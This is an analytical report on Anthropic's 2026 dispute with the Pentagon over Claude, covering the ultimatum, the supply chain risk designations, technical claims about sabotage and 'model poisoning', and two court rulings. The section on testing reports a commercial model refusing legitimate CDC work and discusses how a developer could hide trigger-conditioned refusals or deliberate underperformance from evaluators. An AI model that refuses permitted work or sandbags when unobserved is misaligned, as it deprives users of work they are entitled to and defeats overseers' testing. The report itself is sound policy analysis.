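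The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the executive asked a question. Officials could still reasonably have been uneasy, because the operation was highly sensitive and the executive apparently raised the matter with a contractor rather than with the Pentagon. They could also have wondered what Anthropic intended to do with the answer. But Anthropic could not see how Claude was used on the classified network, and asking a partner was one of the few ways it could find out.

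Michael's memorandum also states that the terms of service "clearly permitted" the use in question. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's restrictions hindered the military, though it may have affected the Pentagon's trust in the company.

### The February 24 ultimatum

By February the argument had become public. In January Amodei had published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and on February 12 he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth had said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Newspapers described both positions, citing unnamed sources, and Michael and Amodei each complained in their emails about the "noise".

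On February 24 Amodei and Heck met Hegseth in Washington. Heck gave the only detailed account of the meeting in the record, and the government has not challenged it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said he would love to work with the company. He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest Claude was unsafe or insecure.

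The meeting ended with the Pentagon giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats the day of the meeting, citing people familiar with the matter.

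### What the Defense Production Act could have done

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein, writing the day after the meeting, thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which contains the act's main powers of compulsion. President Biden had already applied the act to AI companies, but under a different title and only to make them report on training and safety tests.

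Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government move its order to the front of a supplier's queue. The government regularly uses this power, including for software, and nobody in the dispute questioned it. The title also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War, and both Trump and Biden used the act to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. These broader powers remain largely untested, and one expert told Courthouse News that the government had never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service.

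The Pentagon could have made two different demands. One was for Anthropic to supply the same model without the contractual bans. The government would have argued that Claude's weights and abilities were unchanged and that only the terms of sale differed. Anthropic would have replied that the restrictions are part of what it sells. The company says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, and the regulations generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks neither side was certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government.

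The Pentagon could instead have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop declining certain requests. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly authorize the government to make a company build one. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power plainly. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The bureau relied on a weaker law, and in one of those cases a magistrate judge refused its request. Anthropic could also have argued that its training decisions are expression protected by the First Amendment, though American courts have not settled that question.

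New contract terms would have removed the two bans for the copies of Claude already on classified networks, because the bans existed only in the contract. Retraining would have mattered only for requests that the model refused.

The threat could work even if Hegseth won none of these arguments. The act carries criminal penalties, so a company that receives an order will usually comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency stay. A supplier might well prefer to concede before an order is issued.

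The two threats were hard to reconcile, because a supply chain risk designation implies that a product is too dangerous to keep using, while an order under the Defense Production Act implies that the government cannot do without it. Rozenshtein pointed this out before either threat was carried out, and Anthropic's brief and the California court later emphasized the same point.

An official could think that the military badly needs Claude and still distrust Anthropic. Compelling the company to supply Claude would secure access, at least for a while. Expelling the company would cause the loss of access that the official feared, so it makes sense only if the Pentagon thought it could replace Claude in time or that keeping Claude was more dangerous. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of compulsion by February 27.

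### From refusal to designation

On February 26, Amodei publicly refused, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he argued that AI can undermine democratic values in a few cases and that the technology cannot safely handle some uses.

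President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period, although Amodei had been offering such help for weeks.

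A little over an hour after Trump, Hegseth wrote on X that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and that the company's true objective was "to seize veto power" over military operations. He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that the ban on commercial activity had no basis in statute. Anthropic was still to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, until the department could move to "a better and more patriotic service". Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

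The main dates are not in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon in September, gave much the same chronology.

Hegseth had called his decision final, but negotiations continued. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" and that he was running out of time. He had removed the word "unlawful" from a clause on bulk collection, which he said essentially restored Anthropic's language from the night before. He still required one change, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with".

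The difference is small, but it relates to Amodei's point about gaps in the law. Under a strict reading of Anthropic's phrase, the Pentagon could collect data only where some law permitted it, while Michael's phrase could cover anything the law did not forbid. The email also suggests that, at least for Michael, the wording on autonomous weapons was no longer an obstacle.

Michael's memorandum calling Anthropic "a hostile party" is dated March 2, two days before this email. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received Hegseth's letters on March 4, after Michael's email. The California court concluded that the government had been negotiating a contract in private while punishing the company in public. The government argued that it would hardly have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements. Michael may also have hoped that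 the designation would push Anthropic to accept his last change, though he doesn't say so in the email.

On the same day, The Information, a technology news site, published an internal memo that Amodei had written on February 27. In it he dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". The government later cited the memo as a reason for distrusting Anthropic. Hegseth had signed the determination the day before the memo appeared, so the leak is unlikely to have caused the designation, but it may help explain why the two sides never agreed on those last few words.

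## Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off, and whether the Pentagon could do without it

The designation rests on a single analysis, a four-page memorandum in which Michael called Anthropic "a hostile party." The government's file also holds a contractor's due diligence report from February 26, but it contains no evidence of the dangers Michael described. He finished the memorandum on March 2, one business day after Hegseth had ordered the designation on X. Part of the memorandum concerns Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations, but the main danger it describes is a technical one, that the company could make Claude fail while American forces were relying on it.

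Michael wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology", or change the model's behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt the military had crossed its red lines. He added that the Pentagon would be running a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". A backdoor can be a way for an outsider to get into a running system, or a behavior hidden in a model's weights that a particular input triggers. Michael did not say which he meant or explain how either would work. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic.

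### What Anthropic could reach

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out their account in its August ruling. The two executives said that Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor and has no further role in the deployment, so it cannot access a running copy or read the prompts.

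A delivered Claude is also a static model, meaning its weights stay the same until the customer installs a different version. It cannot drift in the way Michael described, because it receives no new data from Anthropic after delivery. It can still become less useful as the world changes, because its training data doesn't cover later events, but this happens to every vendor's model, and the usual remedy is a newer version.

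The monitor in Claude Gov does not let Anthropic switch Claude off either, since it only records risk scores that the company cannot see. The Pentagon could presumably use the scores to look for misuse by its own staff, but whether anyone reads them is not public.

Before a new version of Claude is used, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate its behavior. The evaluators give it prompts that imitate the intended work, then compare its answers with people's answers and baseline results from models. Anthropic only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, and does not run or supervise the evaluations.

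Both witnesses work for Anthropic, but the government and its contractors ran the systems and were well placed to catch a false statement. Government lawyers did not rebut the declarations, and they relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in their own argument.

The government then dropped its main technical claim. In his second declaration, on March 24, Michael omitted the warning he had given a week earlier that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off, and discussed only the risk in updates. When both sides asked for a final ruling, government lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Michael had also mentioned an audit of the Anthropic software already in use, but the lawyers did not claim that it had found anything malicious.

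### The worry about the next version

The government's remaining claim was about future models. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" a model before delivery to reflect the company's "moral and policy judgments", which they called "model poisoning". Michael had already made the argument more plainly on the All In podcast in March. Semafor quotes him as saying that he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that had a "policy bias" from Anthropic's constitution, culture and people, but that Boeing was welcome to use it for commercial jets. The constitution is a document of principles that Anthropic uses in training. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models, so it is unclear how much it shaped Claude Gov.

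The evidence about access does not resolve this worry, because whatever tendencies Anthropic trains into Claude remain in the model on a closed network. The Pentagon chooses when to install a new version and could keep the old one. But better models come out every few months, and a military that stopped updating would soon have a worse tool than its rivals. The appeals court in Washington relied partly on this point when it ruled for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny quotes the court as writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

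However, every other developer also shapes its models in training. The government's lawyers relied on the Pentagon's loss of trust in Anthropic and did not identify any technical feature that made the company more dangerous than its competitors. A new contract would not have removed the risk either, because a company prepared to sabotage a model in secret would hardly be deterred by having agreed to "any lawful use". Yet the Pentagon was still seeking a new contract with Anthropic on March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designation.

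Michael's podcast remark is more plausible than the talk of poisoning, because a model can reflect its makers' outlook without anyone planning sabotage. Claude might, for instance, put less effort into designing a weapon than an airliner. The Pentagon could test this by giving Claude and rival models the same engineering problems.

### What testing can find

The government's only documented case of Claude refusing an agency's work came in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. The public record does not show what the refused prompts were. An obvious guess is that they concerned dangerous pathogens, since a public health agency has to ask about them and there is reason to make a commercial model cautious about them.

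Anthropic told the Pentagon during the negotiations that the problem was "almost resolved". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with the solution. Government lawyers still cited the episode repeatedly. It is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model, but it shows that a vendor's training can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work.

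Officials had worried about this before the designation. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official said in February that the Pentagon could not work with a model that might "unexpectedly block certain applications". Claude Gov could do that because of its training, though its monitor could not.

Testing is good at finding refusals like those at the disease agency. If a model regularly declines a certain kind of question, evaluators who try the customer's real tasks will probably notice on the first day. Rarer refusals take many more prompts to find. If a model declines a fraction *p* of the prompts in some category, and the test prompts are a random sample of that category, the chance that *n* of them produce at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a refusal rate of one in a thousand, 300 prompts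 would produce a refusal only about 26 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent would take about 3,000 prompts.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model might refuse only when a prompt names a particular country, or only after hours of conversation. If the evaluators never create that condition, they will not see the refusal however many prompts they try. A developer who wanted to hide a refusal would choose such a condition. Inspecting the weights would not rule out a hidden refusal, because nobody can yet reliably determine from them what a model will do in every situation.

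Users can see an outright refusal, but a deliberately weak answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Evaluators can detect it only by comparing Claude's performance with that of other models and people. If Claude did well on most logistics problems but oddly badly on those involving one weapon, the comparison would help expose the pattern but would not reveal its cause. Deliberate sabotage, overcautious training and a gap in the training data could all produce the same result.

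Planting such a behavior would also be difficult and risky for Anthropic. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have to guess which words or situations would come up in an operation but not in the evaluators' tests. Discovery would probably destroy its business with governments and seriously harm the rest of its business. The government offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss a planted vulnerability, but it is doubtful that anyone could prove they would catch one, so some risk remains with any vendor's model.

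### If something goes wrong after delivery

Suppose Anthropic learns from commercial customers that one version of Claude sometimes attributes a statement to the wrong speaker when it summarizes long transcripts. The Claude Gov model that intelligence analysts use to sort intercepted calls probably has the same fault.

On the first day Anthropic can do little more than warn the Pentagon and Palantir, the platform partner. It can describe the fault, suggest a workaround such as feeding the model shorter transcripts, and start training a replacement. But it cannot withdraw the faulty version or find out whether an analyst has already relied on a bad summary.

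Palantir is in a better position because it built the software the analysts use to access Claude. It can probably switch off the summary feature, put a warning on the screen or send the task to a different model. How freely it may do any of these things depends on its own contract with the Pentagon.

The Pentagon has the most options. It can order its analysts to stop using the model for transcripts, search its records for decisions that rested on faulty summaries, or keep using the tool if it decides the tool is still worth the risk. When Anthropic delivers a replacement, the cloud providers and the Pentagon have to test it before anyone can use it, and the Pentagon decides what to do with the old version in the meantime.

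A forbidden use is harder for Anthropic to deal with because it would probably not know about it. Suppose an office uses Claude to compile files on thousands of Americans who attended protests. Anthropic might learn of this from an official, a reporter or someone at Palantir. It could then ask questions, but one question about the Maduro operation has already damaged its relations with the Pentagon.

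If Anthropic concluded that the office had broken the usage policy, it would probably have to raise this with Palantir first, since the platform partners are the ones who agreed to the policy. Palantir might be able to close the office's accounts, but doing so would mean siding with a supplier against one of its most important customers, and it could expect the Pentagon to accuse it, too, of seeking a veto. Anthropic could also end the contract or withhold new versions, but the office could keep using the installed copy meanwhile. The Pentagon could stop the work at once, or reply that its lawyers consider the work lawful and do not regard it as mass surveillance. A developer that can update filters inside the deployment, as OpenAI says it can, could also use them to try to block the work.

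### An order to leave and an order to stay

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly after Trump's post of February 27. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform for federal agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access immediately. By the end of the following week, Anthropic's models were no longer available at the Treasury. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

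The Pentagon could not move that fast, and Hegseth's order had given it up to six months. In February, a senior official had told Axios that if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, "there'll have to be an orderly replacement".

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer issued a memorandum giving the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks". It also extended the prohibition to all contracts with defense suppliers. The California court dates the memorandum March 5, while Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court in Washington dates it March 6, so the deadline was September 1 or 2.

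This was difficult for suppliers because some had built Claude into their products, and others had used it to help create products that did not contain it. Trade associations told the court that their members had "no clear guidance" for products that already included work done with Anthropic's help. A supplier can replace a model that answers users' questions, but if Claude wrote part of a program two years ago, it is unclear what removing Claude would involve. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read Hegseth's letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. That reading exempted most of Anthropic's customers but did not solve the problem for contractors.

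Anthropic needed to do little technical work to comply with the order to keep serving the Pentagon, because the installed copies of Claude would run without its help. The Pentagon mainly needed the company to leave the license in place and answer technical questions during the transition.

The order was also hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum. If Anthropic was likely to sabotage Claude when the military crossed its red lines, the danger should have been greatest just after the government had publicly denounced the company. Anthropic pointed out in an emergency motion that the Pentagon was requiring it to provide Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*, a summary of the lawsuit in Washington. But a military at war cannot replace its analysis software immediately, so a gradual withdrawal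 may be the least dangerous way to stop using a supplier it distrusts.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic interfered with Claude during the transition. Little can be inferred from this about the company's intentions, because Anthropic had no means of interfering with a deployed model.

### The March injunction and the Mythos model

The California court's March 26 injunction restored the situation as it stood on February 27, so agencies could again use Claude if they wished. It expressly did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch to other vendors by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

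It is unclear how much access agencies restored. Later in the case, government lawyers argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company after the designation. The two accounts may differ because the Pentagon announced cancellations that the injunction then reversed or delayed.

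The injunction also did not cover a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under a different statute. On April 8 the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that designation, so the Pentagon could continue removing Claude under it.

One day earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work through Project Glasswing. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, and later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports from around this time cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. The White House budget office was reportedly setting up procedures for other agencies to use it.

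The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so one office of the department was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while another was removing the old ones. Mythos was also the kind of product the government's lawyers had warned about, a new version that Anthropic trained while it was in open conflict with the Pentagon. The government gave the court no evidence to explain why the agency would adopt it.

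The agency may have used Mythos because it trusted its ability to contain the model, since it employs some of the world's best specialists in finding hidden flaws in software. Using Mythos to look for security holes may also have been less risky than depending on it in combat. But an agency that reasons this way is weighing the risk of a particular use, which is a much narrower response than banning a company's products from every system.

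In September, the administration was still not entirely aligned on Anthropic, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had led Michael to restate the Pentagon's position.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The search for substitutes took months. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on June 8 that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters on September 10 that all the work in Maven and other Palantir software had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. When he spoke, the removal deadline had passed and about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved.

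The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried the report and noted that the department had used Claude in Maven to analyze intelligence data. Accounts of the delay differ. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) gives more than a month and notes that nobody had explained it. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, gives about two months and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. The shorter figure fits the deadline better, but 정's explanation is plausible because each system needed a replacement that worked with the surrounding software.

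Michael said that the transition had "been great". He said military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He had good reason to present the change as a success, and the Pentagon has not published a comparison. An unnamed official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the tool to their email, so the remark is weak evidence about the models themselves.

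The Pentagon could therefore do without Claude, but it needed about seven months and rival developers who had comparable models ready and would accept the Pentagon's terms. A sudden loss in March would have been harder to handle, but the Pentagon was more likely than Anthropic to cause one, by applying Trump's order to stop using Claude without the six-month exception.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion on September 25 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. That request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Even if Anthropic won the rehearing, the Pentagon would not have to use Claude again. It is not publicly known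 whether the National Security Agency still uses Mythos, or whether the Pentagon counted that model among the products it had stopped using.

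## Two courts on whether a vendor's restrictions are a security risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice on March 3, 2026, under different statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under one of them, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case there and another in the federal district court in San Francisco. It won in San Francisco in August and lost in Washington in September. Both courts had to decide whether a supplier that openly restricts the military's use of its product poses the kind of danger Congress meant the statutes to address.

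### What each statute covers

Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress feared that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, troop command or weapons. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Before the rulings, Lawfare found no case law on either statute and knew of no American company that the government had designated.

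The two definitions are similar but differ in a few words. The wording of section 4713 below comes from quotations in Courthouse News and Bot Mutiny.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate" a product |
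| Purpose or effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Reviewing court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Designation found unlawful on August 27 | Designation upheld on September 25 |

An adversary is an enemy, while "any person" includes a supplier with good intentions. The lists of acts also end with different verbs, "subvert" and "manipulate". Subverting a system means working against its owner, but people can manipulate things innocently, as a pilot manipulates the controls of an airplane. A court can therefore find that Anthropic is not an adversary intent on subversion and still find that it might manipulate its own product.

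Because of this difference, the two rulings don't conflict, at least on definition. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling under section 3252 but held that the ruling did not control the broader law. The government had asked for this result. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government described the two designations as "distinct agency actions".

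The procedures differ too. Section 3252 normally gives a company no warning, but the secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered. The 2018 law normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but the Pentagon skipped that step by claiming urgency.

### The first rulings

Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the San Francisco case, issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked Trump's order to federal agencies, the directive Hegseth posted on X and the designation under section 3252. She had no power over the section 4713 designation, which the appeals court declined to suspend on April 8.

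Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who later decided the case, issued the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The judges decided which side would suffer more in the meantime and left open whether the designation was legal.

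Jones Walker, a law firm, notes that the judges acknowledged the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and told both sides to address three of them. One was about jurisdiction, another was whether the Pentagon had taken any specific procurement action against Anthropic, and the third was whether Anthropic can affect how its models work before or after delivery. Lin gave great weight to Anthropic's lack of access after delivery, while the appeals court gave great weight to its control over training before delivery.

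Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes a split among the judges at the May 19 hearing. Katsas worried that a model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". According to Courthouse News, Henderson saw no sign of malice or sabotage and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department".

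### Lin's ruling of August 27

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found for Anthropic on free speech, due process and the designation's validity under section 3252. The ruling also covers Trump's order and Hegseth's post, which were much broader than either designation.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect but argued that statements tied to a contract negotiation are not protected. Lin disagreed because Anthropic was taking part in a public debate about the limits of the government's use of AI.

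Lin relied largely on the officials' own words to judge their motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology in his post. In his memorandum, Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin also thought that announcing the punishment on social media before officials had begun the formal process made little sense except as an attempt to make an example of the company.

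The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech. Its lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without public comment. Lin responded by citing their other argument that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have removed the risk, and the refusal alone could hardly explain the designation.

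This argument is good but not conclusive, because a customer can learn something about a supplier from a refusal. Officials might have concluded that a company so attached to its limits would also try to train them into its next model, while a company that gave way would not. But Lin also had doubts because the restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised its product. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the government's file from before the dispute became public.

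Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because a ban across all agencies and a boycott by private companies go well beyond ending a contract. She added that the government would lose under that test anyway. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

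The due process claim was about timing. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government generally has to warn a company and hear its side before damaging its reputation and taking away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it had sued. Lin thought a hearing would have mattered a good deal, because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that it could interfere with a deployed model. Secrecy was not an obstacle, since the government later put its whole file on the public docket.

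Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto" and so met the definition in section 3252. Lin read the definition as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it asks probing questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The government asked her to defer to its predictions about security, but she thought that even the greatest deference would not be enough without some specific reason to suspect sabotage.

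The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own rules require. Hegseth asserted that nothing less intrusive would work, but there is no discussion of alternatives in the file or in his six letters to congressional committees, which were identical in content. The rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael, whose job is research and engineering, wrote it instead while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said that his office had taken over this work for AI in a reorganization, but nobody had amended the rule.

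Lin also found the designation arbitrary. During the lawsuit, the government's stated concern had shifted from a shut-off during an operation to a tampered update. She took this shift, along with the haste and the missing steps, as a sign that officials had assembled their reasons to support a decision Hegseth had already announced.

### What Anthropic lost, and what the Pentagon may still do

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had no power, under any law or the Constitution, to order every agency to stop using its products. The company had cited four contracting statutes only in passing, and Judge Lin noted that the Supreme Court does not treat every claim that a president exceeded his statutory authority as a constitutional claim. The loss mattered little to Anthropic because she had already found that agencies violated the company's rights by carrying out the order.

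The departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce and Veterans Affairs, along with NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, had taken only interim steps, so Lin cleared them of imposing an unauthorized sanction. They still lost on free speech and due process. The Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and a few others won on every claim because Anthropic had no evidence that they took part.

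Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". It can lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, and her reasoning does not bar it from asking other suppliers for an "any lawful use" term.

Lin decided to set aside the section 3252 designation and also to issue a permanent injunction, because setting aside the designation alone would have left agencies free to resume carrying out Trump's order. She refused the government's request for a seven-day pause, noting that the government had been under the March injunction for five months and had not identified any harm.

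### The September ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 in a 2–1 decision written by Katsas and joined by Rao. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors posed a risk covered by section 4713.

The majority read section 4713 to apply whenever anyone could change how a product is built or runs and so deprive the user of a function. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

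The wording gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed verbs, the one about introducing an unwanted function. The word would add little if every act on the list already required malice. Congress could also have written a narrower law, as it did in section 3252 eight years earlier.

Anthropic replied that it has no back door and no remote "kill switch". The majority did not need to dispute this, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and the military cannot rely on systems the court called "trapped in amber". A refusal trained into a future model would deny the military a function just as a remote shut-off would, though the Pentagon might find it in testing first.

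The majority also accepted the breadth of the exclusion. The secretary could have examined what each contractor does with Claude and banned only the dangerous uses, but the court accepted his preference for "making a clean break" over the delay and expense of such an inquiry. The court was generous to the Pentagon here, because the exclusion apparently covers even uses that pose little danger to anyone on a battlefield, such as correcting the grammar of a training manual written for the Pentagon.

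### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" out of context. Because the word appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she inferred that it means an intentionally subversive and deceptive act. She concluded that Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Clearinghouse's summary attributes the opposite view to her, evidently because someone left out the word "not".

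Under her reading, the 2018 law would still cover more people than the older one. "Any person" would include a disgruntled engineer, a criminal or an American company that no one would call an adversary, if they acted deceptively, but ordinary business conduct would not become a security risk. She has more difficulty explaining why Congress replaced "subvert" with "manipulate" if it wanted the same idea.

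She also wrote that the company that replaced Anthropic would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...". This warning is about how the Pentagon could use the power and does not settle what the statute's words mean, but judges often ask whether Congress would have granted so much power without saying so more plainly.

### Where the rulings conflict

The courts also disagree about the Constitution, and the different definitions do not explain that disagreement. Lin found that officials punished Anthropic for its public statements. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the Pentagon had acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The judges had signaled this view in April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to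 Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes their order as calling a refusal by Anthropic the "impetus" for the determination.

The courts reviewed different actions, which resolves part of the conflict between their rulings. Lin reviewed Trump's attack on a "woke company" and Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from trading with Anthropic, which are hard to see as a customer's reaction to a rejected clause. The appeals court reviewed only a Pentagon procurement decision, which a refusal of terms explains much better.

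Michael's memorandum was important in both cases. In it, he complained about both the contract terms and Anthropic's conduct in the press. Lin gave more weight to the complaints about the press, and the majority gave more weight to those about the terms. The chronology fits both accounts. Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the term and carried out the threat after it refused, which supports the majority. But the refusal was itself a public statement, and officials attacked its tone as well as its substance. The most natural reading may be that the Pentagon dropped Anthropic because of the refusal, and that anger at the company's publicity helps explain why the government as a whole went so much further.

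The courts also disagree about whether skipping advance notice was harmless. The majority treated any error as harmless because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. Since Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", the majority reasoned, it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. Lin, who was considering a different designation, did not treat such an error as harmless because she could not rule out that Hegseth would have changed his mind if he had heard the facts first. Her view seems more realistic, since a secretary who has publicly called a decision final has strong reasons not to reverse it.

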